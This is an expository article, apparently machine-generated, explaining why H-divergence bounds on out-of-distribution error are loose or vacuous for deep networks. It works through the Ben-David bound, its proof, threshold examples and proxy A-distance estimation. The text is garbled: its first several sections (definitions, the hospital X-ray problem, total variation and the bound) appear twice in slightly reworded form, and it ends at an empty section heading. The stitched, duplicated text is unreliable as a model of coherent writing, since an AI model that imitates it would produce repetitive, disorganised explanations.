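# Why H-divergence bounds on out-of-distribution error are loose for deep networks, and what has replaced them

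## What do H-divergence bounds claim, and when is a bound vacuous?

An H-divergence bound is an upper limit on how often a classifier will be wrong on data from a distribution that differs from its training distribution. Such bounds come from the theory of domain adaptation, a branch of statistical learning theory that covers cases where the task stays the same but the data change. The bound is the sum of the classifier's error on the training distribution, a distance between the training and new distributions, and a term that is small when some single classifier could do well on both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), with spam filters and part-of-speech taggers in mind. For deep neural networks the sum usually exceeds 100%, which makes the bound vacuous, because no classifier can be wrong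 more than 100% of the time.

### The problem

An engineer trains a network on one hospital's large archive of chest X-rays, which its doctors have labeled healthy or diseased. A second hospital wants to use the network. It also has plenty of X-rays, from other scanners and other patients, but nobody has labeled them. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) gives transfer between hospitals as an example of a task at which machine learning often fails. Before relying on the network, the second hospital would like to know what share of its own X-rays the network will misclassify.

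The first hospital's X-rays and labels come from the source distribution, and the second's come from the target distribution. A classifier h assigns each input a label of 0 or 1, though the same kind of analysis covers more labels. Its source error, ε_S(h), is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from the source, and its target error, ε_T(h), is the same probability for the target. This is the 0-1 error, which counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0. We can estimate the source error from the fraction of mistakes in a labeled source sample, but we can't estimate the target error this way because the target sample has no labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) treats this imbalance, with labels abundant in the source and few or absent in the target, as typical of the field.

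The bounds also depend on the hypothesis class H, the set of all classifiers that the learner could have output. For a network of fixed architecture, H contains one classifier for every setting of the weights, including many settings that no sensible training run would reach.

### A distance that samples can measure

The obvious distance between two distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region of input space (many papers double this). If one rule labels both source and target, the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form the same region under both distributions, so the target error can exceed the source error by at most the total variation.

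*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) starts from this total variation bound and gives two reasons to abandon it. Total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also depends on every measurable region, though the only ones that matter are those where a classifier from H could make mistakes.

Both complaints go back to Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004). *Detecting Change in Data Streams* is about detecting when the process that generates a stream of measurements, such as those from a factory, has changed. They point out that two distributions can differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 and still have a total variation distance of 0.2, under their definition, though the difference would not matter in practice. They also cite a result that, over n possible values, some pairs of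 distributions are at least 1/3 apart, yet samples smaller than the order of n^(2/3) will very probably fail to show any difference. Over the real numbers n has no limit, so the sample a test might need has no limit either.

Their remedy was to fix a family of regions in advance and look only there. They describe the resulting distance as "the largest change in probability of a set that the user cares about". In 2006 Ben-David and his co-authors carried it over to classification by letting the classifiers choose the regions: each h in H marks out the inputs that it labels 1. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference in probability that source and target give to any such region:

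$$d_H(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)=1]-\Pr_T[h(x)=1]\big|$$

Unlabeled samples are enough to estimate the H-divergence. The estimate comes from pooling the source and target inputs and finding the classifier in H that best predicts which distribution each input came from. If that classifier's error is e, the divergence between the two samples is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 1/2) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier makes no errors.

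Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance this way for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal and applied to biomedical abstracts. With the raw word features, the approximate distance was 1.796, which corresponds to a discriminator that errs about 5% of the time. Finding the best linear discriminator is computationally intractable, so in practice one trains a decent one instead. They acknowledge that this can only underestimate the distance, whereas a guarantee needs an overestimate.

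### The bound

Error is a kind of disagreement: a classifier is wrong where it disagrees with the true labels. For that reason the proof of the bound needs regions of disagreement between two classifiers, where the H-divergence looks at regions that a single classifier labels 1. The HΔH-divergence makes the change (the Δ stands for symmetric difference, the set of inputs on which exactly one of the two classifiers answers 1):

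$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|$$

Suppose H contains only rules of the form "diseased if the X-ray's average brightness exceeds t". Two such rules disagree on X-rays whose brightness falls between their thresholds. If one such band of brightness contains 5% of the first hospital's X-rays and 45% of the second's, and no other band has a larger difference, the HΔH-divergence is 0.8.

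The last ingredient is the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It stands in for an assumption about labels. A small λ means that one classifier could serve both hospitals, and a large λ means that none can, in which case source labels are a poor guide to the target. Since λ involves target labels, the second hospital cannot compute it. The bound is then

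$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

or, in words, the target error is at most the source error plus half the HΔH-divergence plus the joint error. It holds for every h in H and every pair of distributions, and the proof is a few lines of triangle inequalities. With a source error of 0.05, the divergence of 0.8 from the brightness example and a λ of 0.08, the limit is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.53.

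Papers differ on whether they include a factor of 2 in the definition of the divergence. Here both divergences include it, so the bound uses half the HΔH-divergence, and this half lies between 0 and 1. *Lecture 2* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of course slides, omits the 2 from the definition and the half from the bound, which leaves the bound unchanged.

The bound above is stated as in the 2009 paper, which the journal printed in 2010. The 2006 theorem has the plain H-divergence as its middle term, although its proof already compares the probabilities of disagreement regions. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) added the cases of a learner with a few labeled target examples and of several sources.

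Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea from 0-1 error to other loss functions, such as squared error in regression. For 0-1 error, their discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence. They also traced the underlying definition to a 1996 textbook, which predates the work of Kifer and colleagues.

I think this bound attracted people because it assumes so little, judging from how it was originally presented.

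## What do H-divergence bounds claim, and when is a bound vacuous?

In the theory of domain adaptation, a branch of statistical learning theory, an H-divergence bound is an upper limit on a classifier's error rate when the task stays the same but the data come from a different distribution than the training data. The limit is the sum of the classifier's error on the training distribution, a distance between the two distributions, and a term that is small when some single classifier could do well on both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the first such bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), with spam filters and part-of-speech taggers in mind. For deep neural networks the sum usually exceeds 100%, which makes the bound vacuous, because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time.

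### The problem

Suppose an engineer trains a network on one hospital's large archive of chest X-rays, which its doctors have labeled healthy or diseased. A second hospital wants to use the network. It has plenty of X-rays from other scanners and other patients, but nobody has labeled them. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) gives transfer between hospitals as an example of a task at which machine learning often fails. Before relying on the network, the second hospital wants to know what share of its own X-rays the network will get wrong.

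The first hospital's X-rays and labels come from the source distribution, and the second's come from the target distribution. A classifier h assigns each input one of two labels, 0 or 1 (the same kind of analysis covers more labels). Its source error ε_S(h) is the probability that it mislabels an input from the source, and its target error ε_T(h) is the same probability for the target. Both are 0-1 errors, meaning that every mistake counts as one and every correct answer as zero. The fraction of mistakes in a labeled source sample gives an estimate of the source error, but the target error can't be estimated this way because the target sample has no labels. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, treat having many source labels and few or no target labels as typical of the field.

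The bounds also involve the hypothesis class H, the set of all classifiers that the learner could output. For a network of fixed architecture, H contains one classifier for every setting of the weights, including many settings that no sensible training run would reach.

### A distance that samples can measure

The obvious distance between two distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region of input space (many papers double it). The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form one such region, so if the same rule labels both source and target, the target error exceeds the source error by at most the total variation.

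*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) starts from a bound based on total variation and gives two reasons to look for a better one. Total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Total variation also takes every measurable region into account, when only the regions where a classifier from H could make mistakes matter.

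Both complaints go back to work on detecting when the process behind a stream of measurements has changed, for example in a factory. In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) point out that two distributions can differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 and still have a total variation distance of 0.2, by their definition, though for practical purposes they are the same. They also cite a result that, over n possible values, some pairs of distributions are at least 1/3 apart, yet samples smaller than the order of n^(2/3) will very probably fail to show any difference. Over the real numbers, n has no limit, so neither does the sample size a test might need.

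Their remedy was to fix a family of regions in advance and look only there. They describe the resulting distance as "the largest change in probability of a set that the user cares about". In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues carried it over to classification by letting the classifiers define the regions: each h in H marks out the inputs that it labels 1. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference in probability that source and target give to any such region:

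$$d_H(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)=1]-\Pr_T[h(x)=1]\big|$$

Unlabeled samples are enough to estimate this divergence, provided H is not too rich. One pools equal numbers of source and target inputs and finds the classifier in H that best predicts which distribution each input came from. If its error rate is e, the divergence between the two samples is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 1/2) and 2, the maximum, when it makes no errors.

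The 2006 paper tries this on a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal and applied to biomedical abstracts. With the raw word features, the approximate distance was 1.796, which corresponds to a discriminator that errs about 5% of the time. As the paper acknowledges, finding the best linear discriminator is computationally intractable. Training a decent one instead can only underestimate the distance between the samples, and a guarantee needs an overestimate.

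### The bound

Error is a kind of disagreement: a classifier is wrong where it disagrees with the true labels. The proof of the bound therefore needs regions on which two classifiers disagree, where the H-divergence looks at regions that a single classifier labels 1. The HΔH-divergence makes the change (Δ stands for symmetric difference, the set of inputs on which exactly one of the two classifiers answers 1):

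$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|$$

Suppose H contains only rules of the form "diseased if the X-ray's average brightness exceeds t". Two such rules disagree only on X-rays whose brightness falls in the band between their thresholds. If one band contains 5% of the first hospital's X-rays and 45% of the second's, and no other band has a larger gap, the HΔH-divergence is 0.8.

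The last ingredient is the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. A small λ means that one classifier could serve both hospitals. A large λ means that none can, in which case source labels are a poor guide to the target. Since λ involves target labels, the second hospital cannot compute it. The bound is then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

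or, in words, the target error is at most the source error plus half the HΔH-divergence plus the joint error. The proof is a few lines of triangle inequalities. With a source error of 0.05, the divergence of 0.8 from the brightness example and a λ of 0.08, the limit is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.53.

Papers differ in whether they define these divergences with a factor of 2. Here both definitions include it, and half of the HΔH-divergence enters the bound, so that term lies between 0 and 1. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides (Feng and Tian, 2024), omits the 2 from the definition and therefore the half from the bound, which gives the same result.

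The inequality holds for every h in H and every pair of distributions, and it does not require the two hospitals' doctors to label by the same rule. But Ben-David and colleagues note that without assumptions on how source and target relate, a bound can only be relative to some benchmark. Here the benchmark is the best joint classifier, which enters the bound through λ.

The form above comes from the 2009 paper, which the journal printed in 2010. The 2006 theorem instead has the plain H-divergence as its middle term, although its proof already compares the probabilities of disagreement regions. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, covered learners that also have a few labeled target examples, or several sources. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea from 0-1 error to other ways of scoring mistakes, such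 as squared error in regression. For 0-1 error, their discrepancy distance is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. They also trace the underlying definition to a 1996 work that predates Kifer and colleagues.

### From true probabilities to samples

Every term so far is a true probability, which we could know only with unlimited data. Replacing these probabilities with sample estimates adds terms that rely on uniform convergence.

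For a classifier chosen before seeing the data, the error on a few thousand examples estimates the true error to within a couple of percentage points. This estimate becomes unreliable after training, because training uses the same sample to choose the classifier. If you flip a thousand fair coins ten times each, more likely than not at least one will land heads every time, even though it isn't biased. Similarly, a large H will contain classifiers that do well on the sample by luck, and training favors them. Uniform convergence addresses this by guaranteeing that, with high probability, sample averages are close to true averages for every classifier in H at once, including whichever one training selects.

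How close they are depends on how rich H is, and the classical measure of richness is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but cannot do so for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. Write d for the VC dimension of H, m for the number of labeled source examples and m′ for the number of unlabeled examples from each distribution. Combining the sample terms of the 2006 and 2009 papers gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

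$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{m}\Big(d\log\tfrac{2em}{d}+\log\tfrac4\delta\Big)}+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\tfrac{2d\log(2m')+\log\frac2\delta}{m'}}+\lambda$$

where hats mark sample estimates. The first square root pays for estimating the source error and the second for estimating the divergence. Both shrink as the samples grow and swell with d.

They can be very large even for simple models. The 2009 paper illustrates its theory with linear classifiers that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, using 1,600 features (hence d = 1,601) and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabeled reviews per type of product. At δ = 0.05, the second square-root term, including its factor of 4, is between about 9 and 10. Reducing that term alone to 1 would take about 730,000 unlabeled reviews per type of product. Ben-David and colleagues left the term out of their plots and warned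 that they had far too little data for the bound to yield meaningful numbers.

### Vacuous bounds

A bound on a classifier's error rate is vacuous when it is 1 or more. Such a bound is valid but uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. It holds for any classifier, including an untrained one or one built to give wrong answers. Zhao (2026) similarly notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a uniform convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

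Even a bound below 1 can be too weak to show that a network beats guessing. In the brightness example, the bound of 0.53 means that the network is wrong on at most 53% of the second hospital's X-rays. A coin flip would be wrong on about half of them, so the bound gives the hospital no reason to prefer the network to a coin. On a task with ten equally common labels, though, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, and a bound of 0.53 would show that the network does much better.

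The bound can be loose even when the source and target distributions are identical and sampling error is ignored. Suppose the best classifier in H has an error of 35% on both. The divergence is zero, but even if training finds that classifier, the bound adds its source error of 0.35 to a λ of 0.70, giving a vacuous 1.05. In general, the bound is at least three times the best achievable error, a constant that Feng and Tian also remark on. Mansour and colleagues had earlier objected that the bound might become vacuous at moderate error rates, and offered a variant that avoids the tripling in some cases. Tripling an error of 2% gives only 6%, so the looseness for modern networks must mostly have other causes.

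A vacuous bound can still be useful for some purposes. In the review experiments, the computed bound and the true error followed similar curves as the mix of source and target training data varied, and the mix that minimized the bound also gave low true error. This held even though the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2 when the source was books or DVDs. That may be enough for someone designing a training method, but the second hospital needs the bound's value itself to be informative.

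### Two worst cases

The bound takes a worst case over H in two places, which need different remedies. The first is in the divergence. For a given trained network, the proof requires only the disagreement between that network and the best joint classifier, but the HΔH-divergence replaces this pair with the worst pair in the whole class. Even unlimited data would not lower that maximum, and only taking it over fewer pairs can.

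The bound also assumes a worst case when estimating its terms from finite samples. Uniform convergence must hold for every classifier in the hypothesis class, including those that training would never select, and the VC dimension determines the size of the resulting penalty. The penalty goes to zero with unlimited data, but a network with millions of weights may need far more data than is available. In that case, a tighter bound has to take into account which classifiers training is likely to produce.

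A computed distance can be large because the domains differ or because the classifier has enough features to separate even two samples from the same domain, and the number alone doesn't show which. The tagger's distance of 1.796 came from 3 million features and one million words. A good part of it surely reflects the large difference in vocabulary between financial news and biomedical abstracts. But with three times as many features as words, a linear discriminator might also have separated two samples of the Wall Street Journal.

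## Why is the divergence term large even with unlimited data?

More X-rays can't lower the divergence term, because the proof takes the worst case over pairs of classifiers before it uses any sample. We can go through the proof line by line to see how much this and every other step loosens the bound.

### The proof, line by line

Write ε_T(h, h′) for the probability that two classifiers disagree on a target input, and ε_S(h, h′) for the same probability on the source. Let h be the trained network and h* the best joint classifier, whose source and target errors add up to λ. In their 2009 paper, Ben-David and colleagues begin with a triangle inequality:

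$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

If h mislabels an X-ray, then either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree about it. An X-ray that h labels correctly and h* mislabels adds nothing to the left-hand side but counts in both terms on the right, so the right-hand side exceeds the left by twice the probability of such an X-ray.

The next line brings in the source, and it is exact:

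$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)=\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\big[\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)-\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\big]$$

The bracket is what Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call the disagreement discrepancy of the pair: how often the two classifiers disagree on the target, minus how often they disagree on the source. It can be negative, which is good news for the second hospital. The proof throws this news away by taking the absolute value, and then it puts the largest value that any pair in H attains in place of the value for h and h*:

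$$\big|\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)-\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\big|\le\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$$

What remains is the disagreement on the source, and a second triangle inequality deals with it:

$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$$

If two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the sum of their source errors is an upper bound on how often they disagree on source inputs. With only two labels, they agree whenever both are wrong, so this bound is too large by twice the probability that both err on the same source input.

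Adding everything up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ. Keeping track of the losses also gives an exact expression for the slack, the gap between the bound and the true target error (again with two labels):

$$2\Pr_T[h\text{ right},\,h^*\text{ wrong}]+2\Pr_S[\text{both wrong}]+\Big(\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}-\big[\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)-\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\big]\Big)$$

The first two terms come from the triangle inequalities. Both count only inputs that h* gets wrong, so together they are at most 2λ. In the brightness example, where λ was 0.08, they account for at most 0.16 of the limit of 0.53. When some network in H does well at both hospitals, the triangle inequalities add little looseness, so any serious looseness must come from the last term.

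### A bound of 0.51 for a classifier that makes no target errors

The divergence term can be large even when H is a very simple class. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. H is the set of all rules that label an input 1 when it exceeds some threshold t. The true rule has t = 0.31, and training has produced the rule with t = 0.30.

The learned and true thresholds give different labels only to inputs between 0.30 and 0.31. That interval contains 1% of the source distribution and none of the target, so the source error is 0.01 and the target error is 0. The joint error λ is also 0, because the true threshold belongs to H.

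Any two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so half the HΔH-divergence is the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target give to a single interval. Only source inputs fall below 0.5, only target inputs fall above 1, and the two densities are equal in between. The largest difference is therefore 0.5, which is reached by the thresholds at 0 and 0.5 and by those at 1 and 1.5. The bound is 0.01 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.51, even though the class has VC dimension 1 and every probability is known exactly.

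The triangle inequalities cost nothing here, since h* is never wrong. The disagreement discrepancy of the learned and true thresholds is −0.01. Taking its absolute value costs 0.02, and moving from this pair to the worst pair costs the other 0.49. Yet the thresholds at 0 and 0.5 misclassify 31% and 19% of source inputs, and no sensible training run would output either of them. (Holding one member of the pair at the learned threshold already gives a smaller value.)

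A larger shift makes the bound vacuous. If the target is uniform on [1, 2], the interval from 0 to 1 contains all the source and none of the target. Half the divergence is then 1 and the bound is 1.01, even though the learned threshold still labels every target input correctly.

The divergence term of 0.5 is sometimes exactly right. In the earlier example with the target on [0.5, 1.5], if the true threshold is 1.5 and the learned one is 1, every source input has the label 0 and the learned threshold classifies all of them correctly. It misclassifies half of the target inputs. The bound gives 0 + 0.5 + 0, which is the true target error. A guarantee that covers every threshold and every true rule in H therefore can't replace the 0.5 with a smaller number.

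The divergence depends only on unlabeled inputs, so it has the same value whether the true threshold is 0.31 or 1.5. We can tell from the source labels that it is 0.31, because they switch from 0 to 1 there. We could also work out that the target error is 0 from the terms of the bound alone. If λ is 0, the true rule is a threshold, and if the learned threshold of 0.30 has a source error of 0.01, the true one must be at 0.29 or 0.31. The target error is 0 in both cases, but the bound adds its terms together and gives an upper limit of 0.51.

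Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call bounds of this kind overly pessimistic because they express the performance of the worst member of the class. They propose measuring the difficulty of a problem by how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has its labeled source sample and its unlabeled target sample. With unlimited source data and a true threshold of 0.31, no uncertainty about the target labels remains. With a true threshold of 1.5, the learner can tell from the source labels only that the threshold is at least 1, so the labels of all target inputs beyond 1 remain uncertain. Their measure also requires a probability distribution over possible combinations of source, target and labeling rule, which the second hospital would have to obtain.

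### A fixed surcharge

The bound has the form "source error plus a constant", so it can't fall below the constant, however small the source error. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows how loose this can make the bound, using another threshold problem. The source is uniform on [0, 2], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and the true threshold is 1/2. The target error is exactly twice the source error for any learned threshold between 0 and 1, because the target density there is twice the source density, and at most twice for thresholds above 1. A source error of 1% therefore guarantees a target error of at most 2%. But half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, because the interval [0, 1] contains half of the source and all of the target, so the bound at that source error is again 0.51.

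Hanneke and Kpotufe use a milder distance, which fixes one member of the pair at the true threshold. In their example this distance is 1/4, and it approaches 1/2 as the true threshold moves towards 0. With a distance of 1/4, the bound cannot guarantee a target error below 25%, however much source data there is. But the actual error in their example goes to zero as source data accumulate, at the same rate as with labeled target data.

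Their alternative compares errors by proportion. When the labels contain no noise and H contains the true rule, a transfer exponent is a number ρ for which some constant C satisfies

$$C\,\varepsilon_S(h)\ge\varepsilon_T(h)^{\rho}\quad\text{for every }h\in H$$

In the example, ρ is 1 and C is 2. A larger ρ means slower transfer. Suppose the density of source inputs near the true threshold is proportional to the distance from it, while target inputs remain evenly spread. Then ρ is 2, and the learner has to cut the source error to a quarter to halve the target error.

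Swapping the source and target in that last case makes transfer easy, with each halving of the source error cutting the target error to a quarter. The HΔH-divergence doesn't reflect this change, because it takes the absolute value of a difference and is therefore the same in both directions. Hanneke and Kpotufe make the same criticism of every other symmetric distance. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) had earlier described a range of reasonable situations in which a learner with only source data can transfer quickly even though the usual divergences stay large.

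These results describe how fast the error falls, but the second hospital can't use them to calculate its own error, because the exponent and its constant generally depend on the unknown true rule. They do show that transfer can be easy even when the divergence is large, so a large divergence is not by itself evidence that a classifier will fail.

### The same classifier in a larger class

The divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, so adding classifiers to the class can never lower it. For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 equal cells, with source inputs uniform over the odd-numbered cells and target inputs uniform over the even-numbered ones. Each cell then holds 2% of one distribution and none of the other.

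We first take H to be the set of all thresholds, so the region where two hypotheses disagree is a single interval. Source and target cells alternate along the interval, so its source and target probabilities differ by at most one cell's probability, 0.02. This maximum difference is half the HΔH-divergence. If the true threshold is 0.31 and the learned one is 0.30, they disagree only on cell 31, a source cell. The source error is then 0.02 and the target error is 0. The bound on target error is 0.02 (source error) + 0.02 (half the divergence) + 0 (the lowest joint error in H) = 0.04.

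Now let H contain every rule that starts with the label 0 on the far left and switches labels at most 50 times. Two such rules can disagree on a union of up to 50 separate intervals, including the union of exactly the 50 source cells, which has probability 1 under the source and 0 under the target. Half the divergence is now 1 and the bound is 1.02. The learned threshold, the true threshold, the data and both error rates are unchanged, and λ is still 0, so only the added classifiers, which training could have produced but didn't, turned the bound from informative to vacuous.

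Between these extremes, the divergence grows steadily with capacity. Each interval contributes at most 0.02, so unions of 10 intervals reach 0.2 and unions of 25 reach 0.5. At 50 intervals, the term equals the total variation distance, which is 1 for any two distributions that share no inputs. If H can mark out any region, the H-divergence has no advantage over total variation, because the supremum again runs over all measurable sets. Feng and Tian identify taking this supremum as one of the loose steps in the proof of the total variation bound.

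The divergence depends less on whether source and target share any inputs than on whether classifiers in H can distinguish the two distributions. In another example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, the source is uniform on one sphere, the target is uniform on a sphere of a different size with the same center, and H contains only classifiers with flat boundaries through that center. The distributions share no inputs, but the divergence is 0 because any two of these classifiers disagree on the same fraction of each sphere, which depends only on the angle between their boundaries. If H also contains the rule "farther from the center than r", for a radius r between the two, and the rule that labels everything 0, then these two rules disagree on all of one sphere and none of the other, so half the divergence rises to 1.

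The second hospital could do the calculation with a smaller class, because with true probabilities the inequality holds for any H that contains the trained classifier. But λ would then be the joint error of the best classifier in the smaller class, and the hospital would need target labels to check that it is still small.

### When a network can recognize the hospital

Deep networks are at the far end of this scale. Suppose that the second hospital's scanner produces slightly darker edges, and that some setting of the weights makes a network label an X-ray 1 when its edges are dark. Another setting makes the network label every X-ray 0. Both belong to H, and the X-rays on which they disagree are those with dark edges. If that describes nearly all X-rays from the second hospital and almost none from the first, half the HΔH-divergence is close to 1. The darkness of the edges may have nothing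 to do with disease, and the network that the hospital wants to use may ignore it altogether. Zhao makes the same connection for the features inside a network: if a classifier can easily distinguish source from target in those features, the discrepancy is large and the bound loose. (Some methods accordingly train the features to hide the domain.)

Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional example in which the hypothesis class is straight lines and the task is to tell squares from circles. The source points are labeled, and the target points, whose labels are unknown, lie elsewhere in the plane. One line separates all source points from all target points, so the H-divergence is at its maximum. Two other lines disagree on every point in one group and on none in the other, so the HΔH-divergence is also at its maximum. Both bounds are therefore vacuous whichever line the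 learner chooses and however the target points are labeled. The true boundary could bend so that the trained classifier gets every target point wrong, but Rosenfeld and Garg think this is unlikely in practice because nobody chooses the true labels to make the classifier fail. I would add that even if they are wrong, the divergence can't be used to tell whether the classifier will fail, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

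To see how near the maximum a real problem lies, researchers use the estimate 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. It goes by the name of proxy A-distance, after Kifer and colleagues' name for a distance over a chosen family A of regions. The formula takes one line to derive. Suppose the domain classifier answers "target" on a region A. Given equal numbers of source and target inputs, it errs on source inputs inside A and target inputs outside A, so its error rate is

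$$e=\tfrac12\big(\Pr_S[A]+1-\Pr_T[A]\big),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\Pr_T[A]-\Pr_S[A]=1-2e$$

If e is the smallest error of any classifier in H, and H contains the reverse of each classifier, the H-divergence is twice this difference. In the first threshold example, any cut between 0.5 and 1 misclassifies a quarter of the inputs, so the difference is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, as before.

The HΔH-divergence is at least as large as the H-divergence whenever H contains a classifier that labels everything 0, as it does for networks, so the H-divergence sets a minimum value for the bound. With the source error of 0.05 and the λ of 0.08 from the brightness example, the bound can fall below 1 only if the best domain classifier in H gets more than 6.5% of X-rays wrong, and below 0.5 only if it gets more than 31.5% wrong. If a network can identify the hospital correctly for 70% of X-rays, the bound can't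 guarantee that the diagnostic network does better than random guessing.

The 2006 experiment on part-of-speech tagging illustrates how weakly the distance can be related to the error. Ben-David and colleagues compared the raw word features with the same features compressed to 200 dimensions in two ways, by random projection and by structural correspondence learning. Structural correspondence learning describes each feature by how often it occurs with "pivot" features that are frequent in both financial news and biomedical abstracts.

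| Features | Approximate distance (maximum 2) | Tagging error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw words | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Replacing the raw words with the learned features made the distance more than eight times smaller, but the tagging error fell by less than four percentage points. Part of that drop in distance probably comes just from the cut from 3 million features to 200. The random projection gave nearly the same distance as the learned features and more than twice the error. That doesn't count against the bound as a whole, because random features also fit the training data badly and the source-error term picks this up. The comparison between the raw and the learned features is harder to excuse. (The errors are for the full set of tags, while the theory covers two labels, so the numbers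 don't slot directly into the bound.)

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) says that discrepancy-based analyses may often be too pessimistic when the source and target share no inputs. It considers sources and targets that look unrelated in the original data but have some deeper relation, and shows that, under an assumption about that relation, a model can generalize to the target with little or no labeled target data. A divergence computed on the raw inputs can't take such a relation into account.

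### Searching for the worst pair

Computing the divergence term exactly also requires finding the worst pair. This can be done by hand for thresholds, but for networks it means searching over two full sets of weights at once for the largest difference in disagreement. That difference is measured as a share of inputs, so it stays constant under most tiny changes to the weights and then jumps, and the usual training methods can't maximize it directly. They need a smooth substitute, and the pair that maximizes the substitute may not maximize the real quantity.

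Even the much simpler problem of approximating the error of the best single hyperplane is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Breitholtz and Johansson tabulated 25 published adaptation bounds and marked as intractable every one that uses the A-distance, the HΔH-divergence or the discrepancy distance. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) likewise describes the HΔH-divergence as generally hard to compute and optimize, and reports that people train a domain discriminator to approximate it.

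An approximation of this sort can only underestimate the divergence, as in the tagging experiment, so the resulting bound can fall below the true error. In the earlier example, the source lies on [0, 1] and the target on [0.5, 1.5], with a true threshold of 1.5 and a learned one of 1. If a poor search stops at the thresholds 0.4 and 0.6, the interval between them holds 20% of the source and 10% of the target, a difference of 0.1. The bound then limits the target error to 0.10, although the classifier's actual target error is 0.50. The exact divergence would have given a limit of 0.50, so the bound fails only because of the search.

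Proxy A-distance can be too small even when the domain classifier is the best one in H. As Ben-David and colleagues point out in the 2009 paper, the H-divergence may be smaller than the HΔH-divergence that the bound requires, and the gap can be large. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) considers straight-line classifiers with a source spread evenly over a unit square and a target spread evenly along the horizontal segment through its middle. The best single line labels the upper half of the square, including the segment, as target, which misclassifies half of the source and none of the target. The error is 25%, so half the resulting distance is 0.5. But two classifiers with boundaries just above and just below the segment can disagree on the whole segment and on almost none of the square. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 1, twice the value obtained from the best domain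 classifier.

This example shows the same faults as the earlier ones. Suppose the true boundary is the vertical line through the middle of the square. A learned line that misclassifies 1% of the square must cross the segment within 0.01 of the right place, so it misclassifies at most 1% of the target, but the bound is 1.01. If the source and target are swapped, a learner that trains only on the segment can find where the boundary crosses it but cannot tell how the boundary tilts, yet the divergence is the same.

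Even an underestimate of the divergence can prove that the bound is useless. If a trained network distinguishes the two hospitals with 1% error on fresh X-rays, then the exact divergence term is at least 0.98, up to sampling error, because a more thorough search could only raise the estimate.

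## Why do the sample-size terms exceed one for deep networks?

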